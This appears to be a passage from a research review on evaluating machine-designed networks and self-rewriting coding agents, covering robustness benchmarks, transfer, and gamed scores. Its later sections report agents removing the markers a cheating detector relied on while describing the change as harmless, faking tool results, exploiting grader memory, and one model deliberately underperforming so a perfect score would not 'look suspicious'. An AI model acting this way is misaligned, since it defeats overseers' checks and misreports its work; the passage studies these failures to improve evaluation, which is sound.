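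In one experiment, a transformer learned to carry out classical algorithms on problems of certain sizes. It failed at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training, but code layers written by a language-model agent raised its accuracy there from 33% to 79%. The gain is plausible because a correct program follows the same steps at every size, while a network may learn shortcuts that work only at familiar ones. But language models have read many descriptions of classical algorithms, so the agent may already have known the algorithms it needed. The result is stronger evidence of generalisation if the agent never saw failures at the in-between sizes, because if it used them to write its programs, those sizes were discovery tasks.

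doubleAI also let the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash redesign itself. With a code layer that reads the model's own internal state, its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have only a few dozen problems each, so this is a difference of a handful of problems.

This work is the closest in this section to a self-improving meta-learner, but better mathematics scores don't show that the changed model became better at redesigning networks.

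### Testing networks on disturbed inputs

Corruption tests measure how well a network performs on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or noise. The standard version for CIFAR-10 applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five levels of severity.

Adversarial tests look for the most harmful change within a strict limit. The limit is often 8/255 of the full brightness range for each colour value, which people can hardly see. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

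$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the network's error and ε the limit. The gradient shows whether making each colour value brighter or darker would increase the error, and the attack moves every value in the direction that does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If changing any one of them by one unit raises the error by 0.01, changing them all by 8/255 raises it by about 0.96, so tiny changes across the image can together cause a wrong answer.

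FGSM takes a single step and can fail if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change to the image within the limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square Attack, which does not use gradients. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

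### Does accuracy predict robustness?

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared searched and human-designed networks without adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Designed by | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | People | 94.38 | 50.05 | 23.45 |
| DenseNet-169 | People | 94.74 | 53.53 | 26.21 |
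| DARTS | Search | 97.03 | 58.53 | 7.09 |
| NSGA-Net | Search | 96.94 | 66.08 | 11.10 |
| ProxylessNAS | Search | 97.92 | 51.73 | 3.22 |

The searched networks were the most accurate on clean images but by far the weakest under PGD. Most of them did well against FGSM, so testing with that attack alone would have made them look robust.

The search itself may have made the networks more vulnerable to attack. Networks built from random cells in the DARTS search space averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 7% to 10% for networks found by searching the same space. The random networks were about 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, so selecting for accuracy may have reduced robustness somewhat. However, the four random runs varied widely.

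The pattern is less consistent on other datasets. EfficientNet-B4, a scaled-up version of a searched network, kept 17.0% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 10.5% for the best human design. Both figures count a network as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. On a dataset of flowers, DARTS beat four of the five human designs.

The 2020 study's attacks may also have been too weak. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested all 6,466 networks in NAS-Bench-201. The most accurate networks that searches found in that set kept only about 18% accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The networks in the 2020 study kept up to 24% under a similar attack with a limit eight times larger. The two studies tested different networks, but the 2020 attacks also took far fewer steps and could have missed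 some weaknesses.

Adversarial training changes the relation between accuracy and robustness. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, gave all 6,466 networks this training, which took about 107,000 GPU-hours. They then compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
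|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy, both after ordinary training | 0.322 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy, both after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training, PGD accuracy after adversarial training | 0.970 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training, PGD accuracy after adversarial training | 0.382 |

A network's clean accuracy predicts its robustness very well after adversarial training, but poorly without it. Robustness measured before adversarial training is a much weaker predictor of robustness afterward. This may be partly because a strong attack reduces the accuracy of nearly all undefended networks to almost zero, so their ranking is mostly noise.

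The 0.985 figure covers many poor networks as well as good ones, and the two rankings agree less closely among the top networks, which are the ones people would choose. It also comes from one narrow search space and may not hold for layers that agents write from scratch.

### Making robustness part of the score

Jung and colleagues ran the same searches twice, once to find the highest clean accuracy and once to find the highest accuracy under a weak FGSM attack. The table gives the accuracy of the networks found by local search, which makes one small change at a time, averaged over 100 runs:

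| Test | Search for clean accuracy | Search for FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 94.65 | 93.86 |
| FGSM | 63.95 | 69.10 |
| PGD | 41.17 | 48.27 |
| Adaptive PGD | 18.74 | 23.18 |
| Square Attack | 69.59 | 69.47 |
| Average over corruptions | 56.90 | 56.57 |

Including FGSM in the score improved robustness to all three gradient-based attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. It did not improve robustness to Square Attack or corruptions. This supports the prediction that designs are most robust to disturbances included in the search. Jung and colleagues also found that network rankings mostly differed between kinds of corruption, so a network that handles noise well may handle blur badly.

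Scoring networks on their accuracy under attack during the search helped less when the networks were adversarially trained. Wu and colleagues report that local search for clean accuracy found networks with 47.8% accuracy under PGD attacks. Searching directly for PGD accuracy raised this to 48.1%, close to the 48.2% of the best network in the whole search space.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) searched a larger space of architectures and got better results. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, they trained one large network on attacked images, sampled 1,000 smaller networks from it and looked for features that the robust ones shared. Networks with more connections between their layers tended to be more robust. The team used this and other findings to discover a family of networks called RobNets, then gave RobNets and the human designs the same adversarial training. The best RobNet kept 52.6% accuracy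 under a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.5% for DenseNet-121, the most robust human design in the comparison. The two networks had almost identical accuracy on unattacked images.

The same RobNet, retrained on new datasets, also beat ResNet-50 under attack, by 8.4 points on house numbers, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on small ImageNet pictures. This is evidence that a search can find a robust architecture that generalises to other images. But these tests did not include DenseNet, which had been more robust than ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so RobNet's lead over the best human design could be smaller.

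Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used evolution to look for networks that resist attacks even without adversarial training. Their score combines clean accuracy C with A, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct after an FGSM attack. With equal weights it is:

$$F = \frac{2CA}{C + A}$$

This score can rank a useless network above a useful one. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change its answers, so C = 0.1, A = 1 and F = 0.18. A useful network with C = 0.9 and A = 0.05 scores 0.09. The team found this problem in early experiments and now penalises networks that give the same answer too often.

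After longer ordinary training, the best network reached 93% accuracy on clean images and 47% under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM can overstate robustness. They used it because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving the search no way to compare them. The network also resisted attacks that limit the total change to the image, a different kind of limit from the one used in the search, so some of its robustness extended beyond the search conditions. After adversarial training, it kept about 40% accuracy against AutoAttack.

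*HERCULES*, a 2026 survey, describes WsrNAS, a method that searches for networks able to resist attacks of many strengths. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, and finds that adversarial training still substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Comparing two architectures is therefore fair only if both use the same defence.

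### The newest designs

The newest machine-designed architectures have little or no published evidence of this kind. Xu and colleagues report no adversarial or corruption tests for ASI-ARCH's finalists. Jeong and colleagues' section on robustness covers random seeds, search methods and language models, but not disturbed inputs. Loo and Braga-Neto gave robustness to input noise a fifth of the weight in their score, but their comparison of agents with simple rules reports errors only on clean data.

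For ASI-ARCH, suitable tests would include misspelled text, reworded questions and documents longer than those used in training. Long documents matter especially because linear attention has to store everything it reads in a memory of fixed size. DeltaNet and Mamba2 should be trained the same way and given the same tests, with several runs of each. The finalists' small lead on clean text gives little reason to expect them to be more or less robust than the human designs.

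## Judging agents that rewrite their own code

Most architecture searches end with a finished network. A coding agent that rewrites its own code can keep going, because each new version can write the next one. Such agents have done better on tasks, and sometimes with language models, that their search never used. There is much less evidence that they also get better at improving themselves.

### How the loop works

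The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with one simple coding agent. Its harness gives the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the task's hidden tests, and suggests one general improvement.
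3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents may get a further 140.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, or from Polyglot, which covers programming in several languages. The language models' parameters never change, so all the progress comes from changes to the harness. For example, the agents gave themselves a tool for editing part of a file. They also began to attempt each task several times and choose the best result, which helps but uses more computation.

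The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solved half its tasks and 0.047 if it solved a fifth. Once the better agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of leading to better agents.

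A simpler loop would keep a single version and always build on that. Zhang and colleagues tried several alternatives, each for 80 rounds. The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks, and the table shows the best agent's score in per cent:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
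| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not luck. However, these scores come from the discovery tasks. On all of Polyglot, most of which the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full system also spent more, about $22,000 for one run on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for either version in the last two rows.

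### What each system can change

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes a useful test for self-improvement, which is whether a change the system keeps also affects how it produces the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes this test because an agent that receives a better editing tool also uses it to write its successor. But people set the instructions to o1, the rule for choosing parents and the scoring, and these stay fixed.

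*Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) places the system it studies between RRSI, a fixed search, and Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes the changes.

People often confuse three claims about agents that rewrite their own code: that the rewritten agent does better on new tasks, that its new harness also helps other language models, and that the agent has become better at making improvements. If the hard part of self-improvement is deciding what to change, a much better editing tool could make the first two claims true without making the agent any better at improving itself.

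### New tasks

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each benchmark and tested it on the other. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the agent developed there. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred much less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, compared with 50.0% for the agent developed on SWE-bench. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, so an agent developed on them may have little need to build tools for finding and fixing problems across a large project.

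Transfer between programming languages worked better. After a search that used only Python tasks, the agent did much better on other languages than the starting agent did. It also beat Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested on Polyglot for a year.

One way to make the changes more general is to give the agent better evidence about its failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, start from an earlier system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. It bases each change on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also do two other things:

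- It can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, to find a weakness that shows up in both.
- It can compare two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task. If one of them succeeded, the other can adopt its approach.

These comparisons reuse the system's existing records, so they require no extra test runs. The agents still edit themselves, but people designed the kinds of comparison and set how often the system uses each.

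Both systems ran with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the same number of test runs and edits. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley agent reached 77.9% and the Mendel agent reached 93.2%. The researchers then tested the Polyglot agents, without further changes, on harder software problems and on projects in other languages:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
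|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 26.7 | 55.0 |

The Huxley agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot but did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, which looks like meta-overfitting. The Mendel agent kept part of its gain on both benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeat searches. When they tested the new methods by removing the comparison between agents, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley system, even though it could still compare tasks. The gap is about two tasks, so either comparing tasks doesn't help much by itself or the results of single searches vary too much to tell.

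RRSI, whose harnesses gained most on other benchmarks of professional work, restricts the search instead. Xia and colleagues apply several rules to each round:

- **Fewer changes over time.** In the coding experiments, a new version can combine up to four changes at first but only one by the end, which makes it easier to see which change helped.
- **A margin for noise.** Before the search, the team scores the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies. A new version can't replace the current one if it falls below the best score so far by more than this margin.
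- **Removal of dead weight.** If changes to a part of the harness have not raised the score for several rounds, the system tells the language model to remove them.

RRSI also sets a price for extra computation. If the gain is larger than the noise, the rule is:

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the relative increase in the number of tokens the agent uses, and β₀ and β₁ determine how large an increase is allowed for a given gain. In the coding experiments, β₀ was 0.10 and β₁ was 44.5. Each version attempted tasks 178 times, so a gain of four successes raised the score by 0.022 and allowed 110% more tokens, while a gain of seven allowed 185% more.

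The rules about which versions to accept seem to matter most. Removing them lowered the average on three other benchmarks of professional work from 43.6 to 41.0, while removing the limits on proposals lowered it to 41.9. Extra computation may explain some of RRSI's gain over its starting point, since the final harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt and the starting harness used 1.56 million. But it can't explain RRSI's lead over an unrestricted search, which used 3.80 million tokens and scored lower.

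### Other language models

A harness is ordinary code, so people can run it with a different language model. Zhang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench agent this way. With o3-mini, the new harness scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting harness. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0%.

On Polyglot, however, the new harness made almost no difference with models other than o3-mini, which the search had used for its tests. The score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each gain is about three of the 225 tasks, which is too small to support transfer between models, though Zhang and colleagues present the gains as further evidence of it.

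The Mendel harness transferred more consistently. After a search on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Qwen, the researchers ran the starting harness and the two evolved ones with two DeepSeek models:

| Language model | Starting harness | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

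Both harnesses helped the DeepSeek models more than they had helped Qwen. The Mendel harness was ahead by only three or four tasks with each of the three models.

These gains may be large because the starting scores were low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the smaller Flash model with the starting harness, just as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Zhang and colleagues' starting harness. The simple harnesses may have limited the stronger models, in which case almost any sensible repair would have helped a lot. All these SWE-bench tests reused tasks from the search, so they show transfer to a new model but not to new tasks.

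RRSI's results are similar but smaller. Xia and colleagues developed a coding harness with Gemini 3.5 Flash and raised that model's score on the discovery tasks from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same harness raised the score of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2% to 14.6%. That model solves few of these tasks with any harness, which limits how much it can gain.

### Measuring the ability to improve

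The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that its agents become better at improving themselves. The best score on SWE-bench was 50% when the new agents made the changes, compared with 39% when the starting agent made every change. The share of attempts that produced an agent that could still edit code was also higher, at 51.3% rather than 32.5%.

This may work only because the agent's job is programming and changing itself is also programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing research papers would not obviously get better at rewriting its own code. To address this, *Hyperagents* combines a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, in one program that the system can edit. The procedures for choosing parents and scoring stay fixed in the main experiments.

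The system ran for 100 rounds on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out papers, median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The robot's task was to walk forward during the search, but to raise its body as high as possible in the test. The test score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

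With the meta agent frozen, the scores were only 0 and 0.21. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these jobs by hand reached 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly worse than the self-editing system. The self-editing system therefore did about as well without needing anyone to customise it.

To measure the ability to improve directly, the researchers define improvement@k:

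$$\text{imp@}k = S(A_k^*) - S(A)$$

A meta agent, which can't change during the test, makes up to k new task agents from an initial task agent and its descendants. The new agent that does best on validation data is then scored on separate, held-out test data, and imp@k is that score minus the initial agent's score on the same test data. For example, if the initial agent scores 0.20 and the best of up to 50 new agents scores 0.50, the meta agent's imp@50 is 0.30.

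The researchers took agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each result is the median of five runs:

| What the new run started with | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent and meta agent | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Evolved task agent, original meta agent | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Original task agent, evolved meta agent | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
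| Both evolved parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000–0.010 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. During the earlier runs, it had written itself a program for tracking scores and a memory for storing its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that the most accurate reviewer so far rejected too many papers, and planned to combine that reviewer's critical reasoning with the better balance of a later version. Notes like this could help with almost any task.

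The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine also had an imp@50 of zero on this job. These zeros show that its ability to improve agents did not carry over from programming or the other two jobs to mathematics grading. It could still get better at improving agents for programming, since people had designed its instructions for that purpose.

The 0.63 is also easy to misread because part of the gain came from fixing the format of the original task agent's answers, which had earned it a score of zero. The original meta agent is a weak baseline, since it usually failed to get a score above zero in 50 attempts. In another experiment, the researchers started with an evolved meta agent and a good human-designed grader, and let the system keep editing itself for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a useful gain but far smaller than 0.63.

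If improvements to the meta agent kept adding up, a system that started with an evolved meta agent should also pull ahead over a long run. After 200 rounds of continued self-editing, systems that started with evolved agents scored 0.64 and systems that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved meta agent had reached 0.63 within 50 attempts without changing itself, so its main advantage may be a faster start. In the six games of SelfImprove-Bench, no change that Hyperagents made to its own improvement procedure remained at the end of a run.

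### AIDE²

The fullest test of all three claims comes from AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

The search began with AIDE₀, a simple agent that always builds on its best solution so far and includes the full history of its attempts in many of its prompts. The outer loop tested each rewritten agent on machine-learning engineering, difficult planning and optimisation puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Each agent submitted one solution per task, and its grade was the average score of these solutions on private data.

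The agent sees only a separate public score while it works, so a solution that fits the public data too closely should get a low grade. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score.

Each agent also had a fixed budget for each task, covering both the language model and running its code. Unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could not raise its grade simply by spending more.

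Over the eight days of the main run, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, an agent that Weco's staff developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final agent is called AIDE₈₅ because it came from step 85, and an earlier winner is called AIDE₄₇.

AIDE-human also made all 99 proposals. The new agents never took over the outer loop, so this run was a fixed search, although Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement. The run can show that the search found better research agents, but not that they had become better at improving agents.

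The number of accepted changes is weak evidence that the agents really improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a search through 99 candidates no better than the starting design accepts 4.2 of them on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four changes, bringing the average over the three runs to 4.3. The size of the rise is better evidence. Luck alone would produce a rise of 0.075 only if the random error in a single grade had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues don't report this figure, but they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise.

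The research agents had no access to the private data, but the outer loop received the grade after every proposal. The grade therefore still measures performance on the discovery tasks, so tests of generalisation need other benchmarks.

### AIDE² on held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. ALE-Bench has optimisation puzzles from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research projects to improve. All three resemble tasks from the search. In WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is a new kind of problem. Higher scores are better, and the numbers after ± are standard errors:

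| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ had the highest score on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, and AIDE₄₇ had the highest on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Both beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the search found improvements that carry over to tasks it wasn't run on. However, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved between steps 47 and 85.

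Counting wins overstates AIDE₈₅'s advantage over the human-built agent, AIDE-human. AIDE₈₅ won easily on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human may be unusually weak at these puzzles, since it did no better there than AIDE₀. The best evidence that AIDE-human is a strong agent comes from FML-Bench, where it outscored six other research agents. AIDE₈₅ beat it there by only 0.3 points, well within the error.

The weather result is the most interesting because the problem was so different. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ each found the same family of changes to the weather model in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found a comparable solution in at most one. This is only one task with three runs per agent, so it shows that the new agents can transfer to one unfamiliar problem but not how often they would.

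Two features of AIDE₈₅'s code may explain why it did better. It divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tries its best solution in a different style. It also replaces the growing history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about a fiftieth the size of AIDE₀'s on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can try more solutions on a fixed budget. They are also less likely to exceed the language model's length limit, which ended five of AIDE₀'s runs on FML-Bench early.

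Some of the new code does nothing useful. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed a choice. Another addition fixed a bug in a scoring script that failed every test case if one crashed. The fix may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

The new harness, AIDE₈₅, also helped language models other than Gemini 3 Flash, which the research agents had used during the search. It raised the ALE-Bench scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE₀. Some of AIDE₀'s ALE-Bench runs again stopped early because of long prompts, which probably made the difference between the harnesses larger. The gains were smaller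 on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5's gain was within one standard error.

### Reward hacking in AIDE²

A search that rewards high scores could produce agents better at cheating. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine once tampered with its own evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues tested for reward hacking with GPU kernels, small programs that carry out the heavy calculations in a neural network. The agents had to make kernels faster and saw only how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then tested the kernels in real training programs, in 38 combinations of kernel and program.

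A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but either crashed in the training program or lost over half of its speedup there. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Cases of reward hacking | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 21 | 55% |
| AIDE₄₇ | 15 | 39% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 12 | 32% |
| AIDE-human | 15 | 39% |

AIDE₈₅ had nine fewer cases than AIDE₀ but only three fewer than AIDE-human. If the 38 cases were independent, the difference of nine would be about 2 standard errors, and the difference of three only about 0.7. But the cases overlap, because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The results therefore suggest that cheating fell during the search, but there is no good evidence that AIDE₈₅ cheats less than the human-built agent.

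The measure also has two weaknesses. A kernel that is no faster by itself can't count as reward hacking, so an agent that never speeds anything up would show no reward hacking at all. A legitimate kernel can also lose its speedup in a larger program for ordinary technical reasons, and the measure could wrongly count it as reward hacking.

The search did not directly reward agents for avoiding such cases, but the private grade tended to be higher for solutions that work beyond the public test. AIDE₈₅ also adds a reminder to its prompts that private data will decide the score and that solutions should be robust. This reminder may explain some of the fall, though the researchers did not test which changes caused it.

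### Is the improved agent a better improver?

To test this, Srikanth and colleagues let AIDE₄₇ run the outer loop. They call the experiment an ignition test because self-improvement could speed up only if better agents were also better at improving agents. AIDE₄₇ proposed the rewrites in three runs, and AIDE-human proposed them in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started with AIDE₄₇ as the research agent to improve.

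The average final grade was 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ improved the agents and 0.782 when AIDE-human did. AIDE₄₇'s runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human's, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ improves agents faster. But the individual runs varied too much to tell, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

Three runs of each agent are too few, as a rough calculation shows. If the final grades of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.008, four times the difference that the team observed. If one agent really were better by 0.005, each agent would need 32 runs for that difference to reach twice its standard error. At the speed of the main run, each run would last about four days.

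The experiment suggests that AIDE₄₇ is not much worse at this job than AIDE-human, which people spent two years developing. But it compares AIDE₄₇ with no other agent. To find out whether the accepted rewrites made the agent a better improver than it was at the start, the researchers would also need to run the outer loop with AIDE₀ and test the resulting agents on held-out tasks.

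## Checking for gamed scores and for harm the score does not show

Held-out tasks and repeated runs protect against overfitting and luck. They do little to catch a design that exploits a flaw in the grader, and nothing to catch harm that no grader measures. A machine-made design can pass all the earlier tests and still have either problem.

### Why a stronger search finds more flaws

Suppose a search tries many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. One candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the grader and scores 95 out of 100, though its true value is 40. The other candidates' scores are accurate and average 70, with a standard deviation of 5.

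| Candidates tried | Chance of including an exploit | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 83.7 | 78.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 91.8 | 57.0 |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 95.0 | 40.0 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 improves both the score and the true value. Beyond 100, the score keeps rising while the true value collapses. The flaw in the scoring was there from the start, but a small search rarely finds it. A search that builds on its best candidates may find it sooner, because exploiting the flaw even slightly gives a candidate an advantage.

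Rerunning the winner exposes a lucky score but doesn't catch an exploit, because the exploit scores 95 every time. An exploit can also work on held-out tasks if the same code grades them, so a test for meta-overfitting may miss it too.

### Two documented cases

The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score in a side experiment. When its prompt was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling a tool. It even reported that tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. The harness added special markers to the record of every real tool call, and the agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call.

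One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, and left the problem unsolved.

The cheating agent scored higher than the honest one. The evidence of cheating was in its code, where a comment described the change as a switch from text markers to a "structured format". A reader who didn't know how the detector worked could easily have approved this as harmless tidying.

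The second case comes from a fixed search. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write GPU kernels and kept the fast ones that passed a correctness check. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. People outside the company ran the kernels and found that one with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. A kernel could skip much of the calculation and still pass, because the memory it returned already held the correct answer from the reference program.

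An impossible result is a warning sign that a score has been gamed. If a GPU can move 2 terabytes of data per second, an operation that has to read one gigabyte and write another takes at least a millisecond, so a kernel that seems to finish in a fiftieth of that time can't have done the work. This check misses modest cheating, though, and some models may cheat modestly on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

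### Separate hidden graders

A stronger check is to score the finished design with a second grader that the search did not use, preferably one that other people wrote. Outside users did roughly this when they timed Sakana AI's kernels with their own code.

Hiding the grader during the search also helps reduce cheating. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the functions that checked for invented tool calls. But the agent that removed the markers cheated even though those functions were hidden. AIDE² hid its private grades from the research agents, and reward hacking fell during its search, although the researchers did not establish why.

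A hidden grader can fail in several ways:

- It may share a flaw with the visible one, especially if both use the same code.
- Its results may leak. Højmark and colleagues describe a test by the evaluator METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.
- The search may wear it down. Suppose a hidden grader catches nine out of ten exploits, and the search rejects every candidate it catches. In the earlier example, only one candidate in 10,000 would now get through. A search of 10,000 candidates would again have a 63% chance of including one.

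The last problem is a reason to keep one grader out of the search and use it only once, on the final design. If that grader finds an exploit, the researchers have to discard the result, but the search doesn't learn to avoid detection.

### Skill that transfers without the goal

A design can also fail when the grader has no flaw for the search to exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known reinforcement-learning agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right, past the coin. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it had learned a different goal from the intended one.

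Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed a general argument about such failures in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The title refers to trained models that search for actions to achieve some goal, not to update rules like VeLO. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training keeps whatever scores well. It acts on the model's behaviour and never sets the model's goal directly.
2. On varied and difficult tasks, a model that plans may score better than one with a fixed response for every situation. Training may therefore produce models that plan.
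3. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks, so a planning model may end up with a goal that only happens to fit those tasks.
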